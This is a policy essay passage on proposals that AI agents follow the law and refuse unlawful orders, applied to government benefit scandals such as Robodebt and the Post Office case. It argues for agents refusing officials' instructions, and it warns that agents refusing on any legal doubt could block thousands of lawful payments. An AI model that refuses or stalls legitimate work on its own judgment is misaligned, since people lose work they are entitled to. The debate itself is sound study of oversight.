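The most ambitious proposal is that AI systems should refuse to do unlawful work. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing AI agents to obey human laws. It defines agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. As agents improve, they will be able to do more things that would be illegal if a person did them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even under orders to break it, before giving them government power.

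A refusal by the AI system would directly shorten the response lag, which neither a checker nor an advocate can do. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer, could only write an email, and the letters kept going out. If the system that prepares the letters refused, they would stop until somebody overruled it or found another system. This would replace some of the human reluctance that Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to remove. The refusal would also leave a dated record, so a minister could not easily claim later that nobody had objected.

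O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, acknowledges a legal gap in the proposal. The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so at present there is no law for them to follow. His group proposes giving agents legal duties without the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for existing legal analogues to this status, including one in Spain, and examines whether engineers can build obedience to law into a system. The gap may matter less in a benefits office, where officials already have legal duties. An agent there could refuse to do anything that would be unlawful for the official who ordered it.

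It is harder to say how an agent should treat disputed law. The idea gives very different results when applied to the earlier cases.

- *Post Office.* The duty of disclosure was clear, so an agent that prepared the case files and knew of Horizon's bugs should have refused to leave them out.
- *Norway.* An agent that read both the circular and European law might have noticed the conflict in its first week.
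- *Robodebt.* The statute gave an agent grounds to refuse, but officials could have shown it the later in-house advice in favour of averaging.
- *Dutch repayment rule.* An agent that followed the courts would have demanded the money back.

Law-following agents would thus be most useful where the law is clear and officials have missed or ignored it.

An agent that refused to act whenever somebody had raised a legal doubt would also cause harm, because it could hold up thousands of lawful payments. A sensible compromise would be to stop the doubtful cases, continue with the others and refer the question to a named official who must answer in writing. The protection this gives depends on the official, who in Robodebt would have been someone who had already seen legal advice and left it out.

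Governments also choose which systems to buy and what instructions to give them. A department that wants to recover billions has little reason to pick an agent that may refuse, and a test before purchase shows only how the agent behaves during testing. Legislators who want agents that object will probably have to require them by law and assign the testing to a body that does not benefit from the savings.
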